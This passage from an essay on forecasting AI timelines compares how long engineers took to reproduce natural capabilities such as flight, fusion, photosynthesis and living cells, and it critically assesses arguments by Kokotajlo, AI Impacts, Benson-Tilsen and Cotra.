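The editorial's criticism of Langley's method has held up better. Its writer objected that Langley was attempting by "a single act of creative genius" what nature does by gradual correction. Langley had gone straight from unmanned models to a full-sized machine with a man aboard. The Wrights flew a kite in 1899 and gliders in 1900, 1901 and 1902, correcting faults each time before they added an engine. Flight did need many rounds of correction, but the Wrights completed theirs in about four years.

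### What people learned from birds

Birds use their wings both to stay up and to move forward, and early designers copied them by building machines with flapping wings to do both jobs, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The English baronet George Cayley separated the two jobs. In *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), he started with the moment when a large bird at full speed holds its wings still and skims along. At that moment the wings support the bird's weight without driving it forward, so a machine could use fixed wings for lift and an engine for propulsion.

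Cayley also weighed and measured many birds, and found that a rook has about one square foot of wing for each pound of weight and can skim at about 34.5 feet per second. He then worked out an example for a machine that weighed 200 pounds with its pilot and had 200 square feet of wing, tilted at 6° and moving at 35 feet per second. The air presses at right angles to the wing, so holding up 200 pounds also produces a backward force of 200 × tan 6°, or about 21 pounds. To overcome that force at 35 feet per second, the engine must supply 735 foot-pounds per second, or about 1.3 horsepower, not counting the drag of the body or losses in the propeller.

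Birds also helped Cayley reject the mistaken theory of his time that the force on a tilted surface varied with the square of the sine of the angle. At 6°, that force would be about 1% of the force on a surface that meets the air squarely, which would have made flight look hopeless. The French Academy had measured 40% in experiments, and Cayley was convinced that rooks support themselves at angles much smaller than 6°. He credited the curve of their wings and offered an explanation that he admitted might be wrong, but he could plan to use curved wings without knowing why they worked.

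Measurements by the German engineer Otto Lilienthal showed that at very small angles curved wings gave three to seven times as much support as flat ones, according to *Chanute Experiments*, an account of work by the American engineer Octave Chanute. Lilienthal also flew his own gliders, which he balanced by swinging his body, and died after a crash in 1896.

According to Hobbs's *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), the Wrights concluded that control was the basic problem of flight. They thought wing shape was an easier problem that they could settle by experiment, and they used gravity as their first source of power. Their solution let the pilot control rotation about all three axes. A small surface in front raised or lowered the nose, and wires twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. Twisting also increased the drag on the side that rose, which swung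 the nose the wrong way, so in 1902 they added a movable rudder to correct this.

Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, and they went home to Ohio to find out why. Experimenters calculated lift with a formula of this kind:

*L* = *k* × *S* × *v*² × *C*

*L* is the lift, *S* the area of the wing, *v* its speed through the air, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The number *k* gives the pressure of air on a flat surface that meets it at right angles. Many people still used the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton's value of one pound per square foot at 21 feet per second, or about 0.005 with speed in miles per hour. Cayley's experiments had given a lower value, about 0.0039. The Wrights arrived at about 0.0033, so a designer who used Smeaton's number would expect about 50% too much lift.

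To find *C*, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and compared about two hundred model wings on a balance inside it. Orville Wright later wrote, in a letter described by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, that "laboratory work" had made their first powered machine possible.

Orville is also widely quoted as comparing the study of birds to watching a magician, because people who already know the trick notice things they would otherwise miss. Collections of quotations usually give the source as a letter he wrote in 1941, decades after the events, and the remark doesn't entirely fit an earlier letter. In May 1900 Wilbur wrote to Chanute that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their gliders in much the same way. It is hard to say whether the buzzards gave Wilbur the idea or confirmed one he already had. Either way,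 the Wrights had to work out the rest of the control system and measure the forces on a wing for themselves.

### Did engines set the date?

Cayley thought that the only thing people lacked to fly was an engine that produced more power for its weight than animal muscle. Two centuries later, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that this ratio of power to weight had determined the decade in which powered flight arrived. He used flight to argue that the complexity of the brain is little evidence that AI will be hard to build.

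He imagines a debate in the late 1800s. "Shorty" expects a flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle. "Longs" replies that nobody knows how birds soar or keep their balance, and that working out such details could take far longer.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key quantity before he had any data. He then found that the ratio for the Wrights' engine was close to that of bird muscle, and hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. On the graph of these figures, engines improve over time and reach the level of bird muscle at about the date of the first flight. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

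Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, so the engines alone would have a higher power-to-weight ratio, perhaps by a factor of two. The figure for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo thinks none of this changes the overall picture. If engines were improving quickly, an error of a factor of two would indeed change the date when they overtook birds only modestly.

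A more serious limitation is that the graph covers only one invention. Measurements of lift and experience with gliders also improved during the nineteenth century, and a graph of either might show it reaching the level needed for flight around 1900. Kokotajlo's early guess makes it somewhat less likely that he chose the quantity because it fit, although he already knew roughly when aeroplanes and light engines had appeared.

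Cayley's figures, however, illustrate a good physical reason to take engines seriously. He estimated that a one-horsepower steam engine would weigh about 163 pounds with its fire and an hour's coal and water. In his 200-pound example, each horsepower supports only about 150 pounds, so the engine could not have lifted its own weight. A flatter wing angle would have reduced the power needed, but it would have required larger and therefore heavier wings.

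Cayley nevertheless believed that engines had already passed the threshold, and he expected flight "soon". He reasoned that his engine did the work of six men and weighed little more than one man. He had also read that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air with wings, and inferred that the engine could lift five men as easily as Degen lifted himself. The reports had left out the balloon that carried most of Degen's weight, so Cayley had relied on a false existence proof. He was still waiting for a light enough engine in 1853, as *The Rise of the Flying Machine* records.

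Flight came 94 years after Cayley's forecast. A defender of the power-to-weight rule can fairly reply that Cayley chose the wrong threshold. He saw no proof that a man was weaker than a bird of the same weight, but Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle, even at its peak, produces only about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. But this also means the rule gives a useful date only to someone who has measured the threshold correctly.

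### Langley's engine

Langley did not fly first despite his engine's high power-to-weight ratio, so that ratio was not all that mattered. His assistant Charles Manly had rebuilt an unreliable 8-horsepower engine by Stephen Balzer into one that could run for ten hours. According to Google Arts & Culture, it weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio in the world until 1906. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces an account from the National Air and Space Museum, gives the engine's power as 52.4 horsepower, which implies a weight of about 126 pounds.

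Orville Wright calculated that the brothers' engine produced about 12 horsepower in the first flights. Its weight is usually given as about 180 pounds.

| | Wright engine, 1903 | Langley's engine, 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | about 12 hp | 52.4 hp |
| Weight | about 180 lb | about 126 lb |
| Weight per horsepower | 15 lb | 2.4 lb |
| Power per kilogram | about 110 W | about 680 W |

Langley's engine therefore produced about six times as much power per pound as the Wrights'. The Wrights later got nearly 16 horsepower from theirs, which would reduce the ratio to a little under five. Even if cooling water and other equipment doubled the weight of Langley's engine, it would still have produced three times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine did at 12 horsepower.

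The rest of Langley's machine was much worse. He had flown steam-powered models in 1896 and then enlarged the design to carry a man. The museum calls this a "grave error", because the models' aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized aircraft. Doubling every dimension gives the wings four times the area but makes the machine eight times as heavy. Each square foot of wing must carry twice the load, and the stress in the frame also doubles. According to Monash University, Langley spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the added stresses.

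Langley's second attempt, on 8 December 1903, also ended in the river. Manly, who was aboard both times, was still confident in the design after the first crash, and the Smithsonian kept presenting the attempts as a success until 1942. Langley's failure would be weak evidence about the aeroplane if only the launching gear had been at fault. But when pilots tried a modified version of the machine in 1914, during a patent dispute, it stayed up for no more than about five seconds on 35 horsepower. The Wrights' machine flew for 59 seconds in 1903 with about a third of the power and less than half the thrust.

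In a letter of January 1904, which the Shapell Manuscript Foundation reproduces, the Wrights reported that they had more power than they needed for level flight, although the engine was barely up to speed. This was partly because they had reduced the power required. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture reprinted by HackerNoon, Wilbur explained that a pilot who lay flat exposed one square foot to the wind instead of five, which saved half a horsepower.

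### What remains of each argument

Langley's failure shows that a good engine was not enough, and the Wrights showed that by 1903 an exceptional one was not necessary. Wilbur had told engineers in September 1901 that several builders had made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower. That was half the weight his calculation allowed, and those motors were much lighter for their power than the engine he later flew with. The brothers began work on that engine only shortly before Christmas 1902, after they had settled the airframe's characteristics. For them at least, control and wing design took longer than the engine.

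Kokotajlo can answer, largely correctly, that the Wrights found the engine easy because others had spent decades improving engines. Hobbs notes that the Wrights were asking manufacturers for performance beyond the ordinary standard of the time, so a suitable engine was only just achievable. A 12-horsepower engine like the one Cayley described would have weighed nearly 2,000 pounds, while the loaded Flyer weighed at most 745. No improvement in control could have made up for that. Engine weight is the main reason it is hard to see how anyone could have made a controlled, powered flight in 1850.

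Engine power is a less certain guide to the decade. The French engineer Clément Ader may have got a steam-powered machine off the ground in 1890, in an uncontrolled hop of about 50 feet at a height of less than a foot. If his engine was good enough, the threshold was reached 13 years before controlled flight. Counting from Wilbur's lecture, the gap was two years. A range of 2 to 13 years is useful to a forecaster who would otherwise have had no idea of the century, but it is too wide to separate the 1890s from the 1900s. The timing within that range depended on when people solved the problem of control.

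Chanute had put the two arguments together at the time. In a text reproduced by the Otto Lilienthal Museum, he recalled that motors were approaching the relative lightness of birds' muscles. From his study of past failures, published as a book in 1894, he concluded that once a light enough motor existed, lack of stability would be the principal cause of failure.

Kokotajlo also argues more broadly that enough power makes the design problem easier. With engines a hundred times better, he says, people could have flown crude designs, and would have done so even without the Wrights. The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont offers some support, since he flew in 1906 in a very different aeroplane with about four times the Flyer's power, although news of the Wrights' gliders had reached Europe by then. Kokotajlo's own example, a U-shaped craft with rotors at the tips and a low centre of gravity, is weaker,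 because he has since admitted that this would not keep it steady. More power would have widened the choice of workable designs, but someone would still have had to work out how to keep one upright.

Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence about AI, and he wanted someone to check whether other inventions with a natural counterpart followed the same course.

### How efficient was the first aeroplane?

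The Wrights did not have to match birds in efficiency. AI Impacts (2020) compared animals with aircraft to learn how engineers' designs tend to perform relative to evolution's. It used the distance flown per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule, and that distance multiplied by the flier's mass, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). The second measure accounts for the weight a heavy aircraft moves.

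The group chose its cases informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. When these scored fairly close together on the measure that includes mass, it looked for machines built to save energy. It found the Gossamer Albatross, which a cyclist pedalled across the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. It also included several ordinary aircraft "for reasons that are now obscure". These are some of its average figures:

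| | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.12 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |

The butterfly's large lead in distance comes mostly from weighing only about half a gram. On a measure that includes mass, a 747 does about three times as well as the butterfly. That measure is therefore the better guide to the quality of a design, and the albatross does about fifty times as well on it as the Wright Flyer.

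Wind affects both sides of that comparison. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) divides the aeroplane's speed over the ground, 4.4 metres per second, by an energy use of 25–55 kilojoules per second. But the Flyer was flying into a strong wind, so its speed through the air was about three times as high. Using that speed instead would give it a score of about 0.13.

For the bird, *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) uses a ground speed of 12 metres per second and an estimate that the albatross burns about 50 watts. That figure counts the energy from its food but not the energy it takes from the wind, which supplies most of what it needs to fly. In still air, an albatross glides roughly 20 metres forward for each metre it drops. If its muscles turn a quarter of their energy into useful work, it would score about 0.5 by flapping. On this rough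 estimate, the gap is about fourfold.

The figure of fifty is the right one for comparing how much food or fuel each needs, because albatrosses get their energy from the wind. The figure of four is a better comparison of wings and engines. By both measures, the first aeroplane was much less efficient than the bird, but it still flew. Engineers still had not matched the albatross's efficiency when the 747 went into service, so a forecaster who treated that as a requirement for powered flight would have predicted it far too late.

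### A solar aircraft reverses the result

The original version of AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) found that the best animal was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine when the measure took mass into account, and 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient when it counted only distance. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, summarized them as "Evolution mostly won".

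In October 2022 AI Impacts added one aircraft, the Airbus Zephyr S, and reversed its finding on mass times distance per joule. Zephyr is an unmanned aeroplane that weighs 75 kilograms and flies in the stratosphere for weeks. Its score of 111.7 kg·m/J is about fifty times the albatross's average, and AI Impacts reported that "engineers beat evolution" on this measure. The animals' lead on distance alone shrank to a factor of about 200.

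The new score depends on how AI Impacts counted the energy. Its *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) starts with 24 kilograms of batteries, which hold 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or about 37,600 kilojoules when full. It divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by that energy to get 1,490 metres per kilojoule, then multiplies by the aircraft's mass to get the score of 111.7.

This calculation counts only one full battery of energy for the entire flight. But Airbus (2018) says Zephyr runs "exclusively on solar power", and The Engineer's *Airbus's new Zephyr aircraft makes 26-day record maiden flight* explains that its panels both power the flight and charge the batteries. The aircraft therefore used far more energy than one full battery holds. Under this method, a flight twice as long would double the score without any change to the aircraft.

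If sunlight doesn't count as fuel, Zephyr uses none and its efficiency is infinite, so the figure of 111.7 has no clear meaning. AI Impacts could defend the method by pointing out that it also leaves out the energy the albatross gets from wind. But the albatross has to keep eating, and its efficiency stays the same however far it flies.

A score of 111.7 is also physically impossible as a measure of the energy needed to fly. In still air, an aircraft must push with a force equal to its weight divided by its glide ratio, the distance it can glide for each metre of height lost. Even with a perfect motor, its score cannot exceed the glide ratio divided by 9.8, the strength of gravity. Scoring 111.7 would therefore require a glide ratio of about 1,100, while the best gliders have ratios of around 70.

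A fairer estimate counts the energy Zephyr used each day. AI Impacts gives the flight's length as 26 days, but according to the US Army statement it quotes, 26 days was the previous record and the new flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the battery emptied every night, the night flying alone used about 62 full charges, which lowers the score to 1.8 kg·m/J. If the aircraft used the same amount of energy during the day, the score is about 0.9. Zephyr would then be more efficient than a 747 but less than half as efficient as the albatross, as one would expect from the group's 2020 finding.

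## Whether other natural capabilities followed the pattern of flight

Kokotajlo thought that flight would be strong evidence for an early arrival of AI only if it turned out to be typical. To check, a forecaster has to collect other capabilities that people saw in nature before they could build them, and find out how long each took to reproduce and what determined the timing. Choosing which cases to collect is known as the *reference-class problem*. Any future event belongs to many groups of past events, and each group can lead to a different forecast. Human-level AI can be grouped with capabilities seen in nature, but also with large software projects and with inventions that experts expected too early.

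### A plan to compare thirty-two problems

The most ambitious attempt at such a collection is AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019). The group listed 32 problems that evolution and engineers have both faced, including swimming, adhesion, pumping blood, liver function and storing energy. It meant to gather the best natural and engineered solutions to each, with figures for their performance, and then ask five questions:

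1. How long do engineers take to reach half of nature's best performance, to match it, and to double or triple it?
2. What does the curve of their progress look like around the point where they match nature?
3. How much performance does the first matching design give for its energy or mass, compared with nature's best?
4. After matching nature's performance, how long do engineers take to find a more efficient design?
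5. How closely does the first matching design resemble nature's?

The more alike the answers were across problems, the more strongly AI Impacts would expect them to hold for AI.

AI Impacts finished only the study of flight. Its wiki has twelve pages on individual aircraft or animals and one that summarises them. These pages cover energy efficiency, which bears on the third question, but not how long engineers took to match animals. AI Impacts called its figures weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could do, because the sample was small and nothing in it had been optimised purely for the two measures used.

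Even if the project had been finished, it would have provided fewer than 32 independent cases. Seven of the entries are ways of moving and six concern light or sound, so a single advance in motors or sensors could change several answers at once. A forecaster may learn nearly as much from a few very different cases.

### Fusion

The Sun is an existence proof of fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join into heavier ones and release energy. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that fusion powers the stars. Physicists in Cambridge fused deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 1934, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main reactions in stars. Physicists could therefore explain fusion and produce it long before anyone could get useful power from it.

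The Sun produces little heat for its size. Even at its centre, it generates only about 280 watts per cubic metre. A resting human body gives off about 80 watts from 0.07 cubic metres, or roughly 1,100 watts per cubic metre, four times as much. The Sun stays hot because it is so large. An object's heat production grows with its volume, but heat escapes through its surface, and volume grows faster than surface area as the object gets bigger. The Sun's gravity also holds gas at 15 million °C in place without a container.

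Engineers cannot copy this arrangement, because the smallest star that can keep hydrogen fusing has about 8% of the Sun's mass, or some 27,000 times the mass of the Earth. The Sun's fuel would also react too slowly, since an ordinary hydrogen nucleus at the Sun's centre takes billions of years, on average, to fuse. Most reactor designs instead use deuterium and tritium, two heavier forms of hydrogen that react far more readily, and heat them to ten times the temperature of the Sun's core. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts from about 840 cubic metres of hot gas, or *plasma*. That is about two thousand times the power per cubic metre at the centre of the Sun.

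In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a reactor would need. For deuterium and tritium, physicists now usually write the condition for a plasma that keeps itself hot as:

*n* × *T* × *τ* ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Here *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (1 keV corresponds to about 11.6 million °C), and *τ* is the time in seconds the plasma would take to lose its heat. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV just meets the condition if *τ* is two seconds.

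This product is fusion's closest equivalent to an engine's power-to-weight ratio. Someone like Kokotajlo's "Shorty" could have argued that it was the key variable and the rest was detail. From about 1970 to the late 1990s, the best magnetic machines doubled it roughly every two years and came within a small factor of the threshold. Then progress stalled because the next machine, ITER, was so expensive that governments had to build it together. Its managers now expect research to begin in 2034 and full operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039. A forecaster who picked the right variable and extended its trend would still have been wrong by decades.

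Laboratories have made progress by other measures. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, and in 2023 it released 69 megajoules over about five seconds. The National Ignition Facility in California compresses a fuel capsule with lasers. On 5 December 2022 it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and in April 2025 it got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules. But the lasers take about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the 2025 shot returned less than 3% of the energy drawn from the grid. In February 2025 the French machine WEST held a plasma for 22 minutes, though without producing useful fusion power. By 2026 no fusion machine had supplied electricity to a grid.

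The hydrogen bomb released fusion energy on a huge scale in 1952, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control it within two decades. Researchers took 70 years from the first bomb to get more energy out of a fuel capsule than the lasers put in. Governments spent much less than the early plans assumed, which explains part of the delay, but a forecaster in 1955 would have had to predict the budgets as well as the physics.

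### Photosynthesis

Engineers surpassed leaves much more easily, at least at converting the energy in sunlight. The first practical solar cell, which Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1954, converted about 6% of that energy into electricity. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them over a growing season, and the theoretical limit is about 4.6% for most crops and 6% for maize and similar plants. Ordinary solar panels now convert 20–24%. In 2025 the manufacturer LONGi reported 34.85% for a laboratory cell made of two light-absorbing materials.

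The solar cell owed very little to plants. Edmond Becquerel noticed in 1839 that light could produce an electric current, and Bell's researchers later made the cell from silicon pure enough for transistors. Biologists were still working out how plants turn carbon dioxide into sugar when the cell appeared, and they did not see the detailed structure of a photosynthetic reaction centre until the 1980s.

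A leaf, however, makes sugar, which a plant can store through the night or the winter, so a fair comparison requires turning the panel's electricity into fuel as well. Equipment that makes gas from electricity keeps about 40% of the energy, so a panel that is 20% efficient would store 8% of the sunlight's energy, still several times what a crop does. In 2016 Daniel Nocera, Pamela Silver and their colleagues at Harvard combined a catalyst that splits water with bacteria that feed on the hydrogen. They reported about 10% efficiency from sunlight to biomass if a good solar panel supplied the power, but they relied on a living organism for chemistry that a leaf does itself.

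Leaves are still far ahead of solar panels in construction. A plant builds leaves from air, water and minerals at the temperature of its surroundings, repairs them, and makes seeds that grow into more plants. Making a panel requires mines, factories and a furnace that melts silicon at over 1,400 °C. Panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, while the fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day, so the plants recover their energy some 700 times as fast.

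As with flight, engineers reproduced the part of photosynthesis they wanted, energy conversion, by a different mechanism. They did this early but still have not reproduced self-assembly. A forecaster who expected the whole capability to arrive together would have been badly wrong, predicting either energy conversion too late or self-assembly too early.

### Cells with copied genomes

Biologists who build synthetic cells have tried to reproduce the part that solar engineers left out. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium controlled by a synthetic genome. They started from the known DNA sequence of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which is about 1.1 million chemical letters long. They ordered the DNA in short pieces, joined them in yeast and transferred the result to a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the control of the new genome.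 The genome was a copy of the natural one, apart from some deletions and coded "watermarks". One missing letter in an essential gene had delayed the project for weeks.

The institute's next project showed that biologists did not fully understand the genome they had copied. The team wanted the smallest genome that could keep a cell alive and dividing in the laboratory. Their first design, based mainly on what biologists knew about genes, did not work. They then disabled genes at random, saw which cells survived, and, over several rounds, removed the genes that seemed unnecessary. The cell they announced in 2016 had 473 genes, compared with 901 in the 2010 version. Although the team had tried to remove every inessential gene, nobody knew exactly what 149 of the remaining genes (31.5%) did.

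Later work has filled some of the gaps, though none of the teams described here designed a whole cell. In 2021 biologists reported that the minimal cell, which had been dividing into irregular shapes, divided normally once they restored seven genes, several of which had no known role. In 2025 a group in Cambridge rewrote the whole genome of the bacterium *E. coli* to use only 57 of the usual 64 three-letter DNA codes. Also in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a language model trained on genomes to generate roughly 300 complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of them worked. Those sequences were new, but the virus has only 11 genes and relies on its host's machinery to copy itself.

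### Benson-Tilsen's analogy

In *Bioanchors 2* (2026), the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses this history to question forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He suggests that AGI is to the human mind what a synthetic bacterium is to a natural one. He defines a synthetic bacterium as something that can grow, repair itself, avoid toxins, compete and evolve new abilities, and that is either very unlike natural bacteria or made largely independently of them. The Venter Institute's cells don't meet this definition because their makers copied the genes.

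The copied cell is fully alive, but evolution designed it, so its performance is little evidence of whether the people who made it could design one themselves. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models are similar. They really can write programs for some tasks, he says, but this is an unreliable sign of how close their makers are to general intelligence.

He also uses the analogy to show why progress is hard to measure. Suppose someone made fatty droplets that grew and split in two. A video of them might look far more like life than anything before it, but nobody could say how much closer they were to a working bacterium. A sceptic might also point out that synthetic cells can't process fructose, and a few months later someone might make an oil droplet with enzymes that can. The droplet would disprove the claim about fructose, but the sceptic's broader doubts about synthetic life would still be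 sound.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that engineers have less to do than evolution did, because a natural genome is full of redundant and arbitrary features. But he argues that engineers can't tell which features those are, and that knowing some work is avoidable doesn't mean knowing how to avoid it. He calls the analogy between genomes and minds far from perfect, partly because biologists understand genomes better than anyone understands minds.

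The best objection to comparing neural network training with copying a genome is that training has to find a mechanism that produces the behaviour in its examples, whereas the Venter team transferred a set of instructions that already worked. If that mechanism also works on cases unlike any of the examples, the network has done more than copy. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes that no laboratory had published, and a chess program that learns by playing itself has no human moves to imitate. AI developers can also use the same training method to obtain new abilities, whereas copying a genome only reproduces an existing kind of cell.

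AI developers also get better feedback than biologists building synthetic cells. A biologist who tests a new genome may wait days or weeks and then learn only that the cell is dead. Gradient descent uses a network's errors to adjust all its weights many times a minute. Progress on synthetic cells may therefore be slow more because feedback is poor than because the design is difficult.

Benson-Tilsen anticipates part of this reply. He notes that the laboratory method phage-assisted continuous evolution, which makes useful proteins by rapid selection, sometimes beats human designers. Researchers cannot simply use it to make synthetic life, because the signal that guided natural evolution is complex and would take a lot of resources to reproduce. He expects poor substitutes to give only small gains. The disagreement is then about whether AI developers have a training signal that rewards the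 abilities their systems still lack. Results on problems unlike the training examples are good evidence about this, much better than rising scores on familiar kinds of task.

The analogy also sets a standard that many forecasts do not need. A synthetic bacterium fails Benson-Tilsen's test if its makers borrowed too much from nature, but an employer who wants a program written does not care how much the machine borrowed from human programmers. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore stronger against claims about what developers understand, or could build without human examples, than against forecasts of what their systems will be able to do.

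### The comparisons behind Cotra's report

A forecaster could also ignore the dates and ask how much worse engineers' designs usually are than nature's. This question mattered to Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, because she used the brain as a starting point for estimating how much computation *transformative AI* would take. By this she meant AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. If engineers usually need more energy or material than evolution to get the same result, an artificial system may also need more computation than a brain.

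One of her technical advisers had compared several human-made devices with their natural counterparts in a short, informal set of notes. These were the main results:

| Human-made | Natural | Measure | Human-made result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | Energy used | about 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10–100 times worse |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight converted | about 10 times better |
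| Solar panel | Water plants | Time to pay back its energy | about 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Eye | Overall performance for its power | 1,000–10,000 times worse |
| V100 computer chip | Brain | Computation per unit of energy | 10–100 times worse |

The adviser concluded that human-made devices typically run 100 to 1,000 times less efficiently than natural ones, and that manufacturing adds a further gap of 100 to 10,000 times. He was surprised by how small and consistent the gaps were.

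Several of the figures rest on doubtful assumptions. The kidneys use roughly 8% of the energy the body needs at rest, or about 6 watts. A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week, which is less than 30 times as much. The notes' estimate of half a watt for the kidneys assumes that an organ with 0.5% of the body's mass uses about the same share of its energy. The payback time for solar panels, about 4,000 days, is also too long because the calculation treats a panel's whole price as spending on energy. The more usual estimate of one year reduces the gap from four orders of magnitude to about three.

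The gap also changes over time. A Celeron processor from 2000 performed about 500 million operations a second on 20 watts. Nvidia's V100 chip, introduced in 2017, performed about 50 trillion on 300 watts, nearly 7,000 times as many for the same energy. The adviser discounted this to about a thousandfold, but the same comparison in 2000 would still have put computers much further behind the brain. Camera sensors, by contrast, seem to have improved little between 2003 and 2008.

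If evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible designs, the gap between them might be similar in different fields, because it might depend mainly on how powerful each search is. But engineers should then also be catching up at similar rates in different fields, and the figures for chips and cameras suggest they are not.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made only a modest adjustment. Her central estimate was that a transformative model working at human speed would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, the generally poor efficiency of human-made designs also gave her a reason to think that training would take more computation than a brain performs between birth and adulthood. The direction of the adjustment is reasonable, since most of the comparisons favour nature.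 Its size depends much more on judgement, because the human-made designs range from ten times better than nature's to ten thousand times worse.

### The dates side by side

Each date in the following table depends on a choice about what counts.

| Capability | Observed in nature | Mechanism understood | First reproduction | Parity with nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Prehistory | In outline, 1809 | 1903 | Passed in speed and load; not in the monarch butterfly's distance per unit of energy |
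| Nitrogen fixation | 1886 | Still incomplete in 2018 | 1909 | Passed in output; not under mild conditions |
| Fusion | Sunlight in prehistory; its source suggested in 1920 | 1939 | 1934 in a laboratory; 1952 in a bomb; 2022 with more energy out than laser light in | Passed in power per cubic metre; no lasting net power |
| Photosynthesis | 1779, when Jan Ingenhousz showed that plants need light | Carbon chemistry in the 1950s; structure in the 1980s | 1954, as electricity | Passed in energy conversion; not in self-assembly |
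| Living cells | Bacteria seen in 1676 | Still incomplete | 2010, with a copied genome | No cell designed from scratch |

The intervals vary too much for their average to be useful. Ammonia took 23 years from Hellriegel's announcement, the solar cell 175 years from Ingenhousz's experiments, and the copied cell 334 years from the first observation of bacteria in 1676. Most of this variation has little to do with difficulty. Nobody was trying to build a bacterium in 1676, so the years before anyone tried are not evidence of how long the work would take.

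Chemists made ammonia, and engineers made solar cells, before anyone fully understood nitrogen fixation or photosynthesis. Physicists understood the Sun's reactions in 1939 but still cannot run a power station on fusion. Fully understanding nature's mechanism was therefore neither necessary for success nor enough to bring it quickly. Engineers succeeded early where they could use a different mechanism on a convenient scale and needed to reproduce only part of what nature does.

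Advances in other industries also strongly affected the dates. Aeroplanes needed lighter engines, ammonia plants needed strong steel, solar cells needed pure silicon and synthetic genomes needed affordable DNA. This partly supports Kokotajlo's view that an enabling technology can determine roughly when an invention becomes possible. Fusion is the exception because no other industry was going to build the next machine, which should worry anyone who relies on a single trend.

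### Capabilities that nobody counts

These cases are not a random sample, because writers remember flight for its success and fusion for its expensive failures. They rarely mention the many natural abilities that nobody has seriously tried to reproduce, for example by making a house that grows from a seed. Counting only the famous cases makes reproduction look more certain than it is.

Cotra's adviser saw the same problem with organs. An artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless to a patient, so companies have little reason to develop it, and it never appears in comparisons with nature. He also noted that biologists have not described many of the liver's functions well enough for anyone to replace them, and worried that this might be true of the hardest biological problems.

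Leaving out unfinished projects biases the estimate of how long success takes downward. Suppose three projects succeeded after 20, 60 and 100 years, while two others are still going after 70 and 90. The average for the successes is 60 years. If every project has the same small chance of success each year, a better estimate is the total years worked on all five projects divided by the number of successes, which is 340/3, or about 113 years.

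A list of famous struggles is also biased in the other direction, making natural capabilities look harder to reproduce than they were. It leaves out some inventions because engineers reproduced the useful part so thoroughly that people forget there was a natural counterpart. Few users of a microphone, a water pump or a tube of glue think of ears, hearts or mussels.

A fairer list would start with the abilities described in a textbook of plant and animal physiology and record whether engineers had tried to reproduce each one, when they started and what happened. AI Impacts' 32 problems are the nearest thing to such a list, but engineers had already worked on most of them with some success.

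## What makes a natural capability look harder or easier to build than it is

A forecaster without a good list of past inventions may judge how hard a natural capability is to build by how hard it looks. That judgement can be wrong in either direction. The brain is so intricate that a machine with the same abilities can seem centuries away. Yet people see, talk and pick up cups so easily that these skills can seem simple to program.

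### Arguing from the brain's complexity

Kokotajlo thinks that one common argument against the early arrival of transformative AI is worthless. It has this form:

1. The brain has some property that seems important to how it works.
2. Nobody knows how to give AI this property.
3. Evolution took a long time to give it to brains.
4. Therefore transformative AI is not near.

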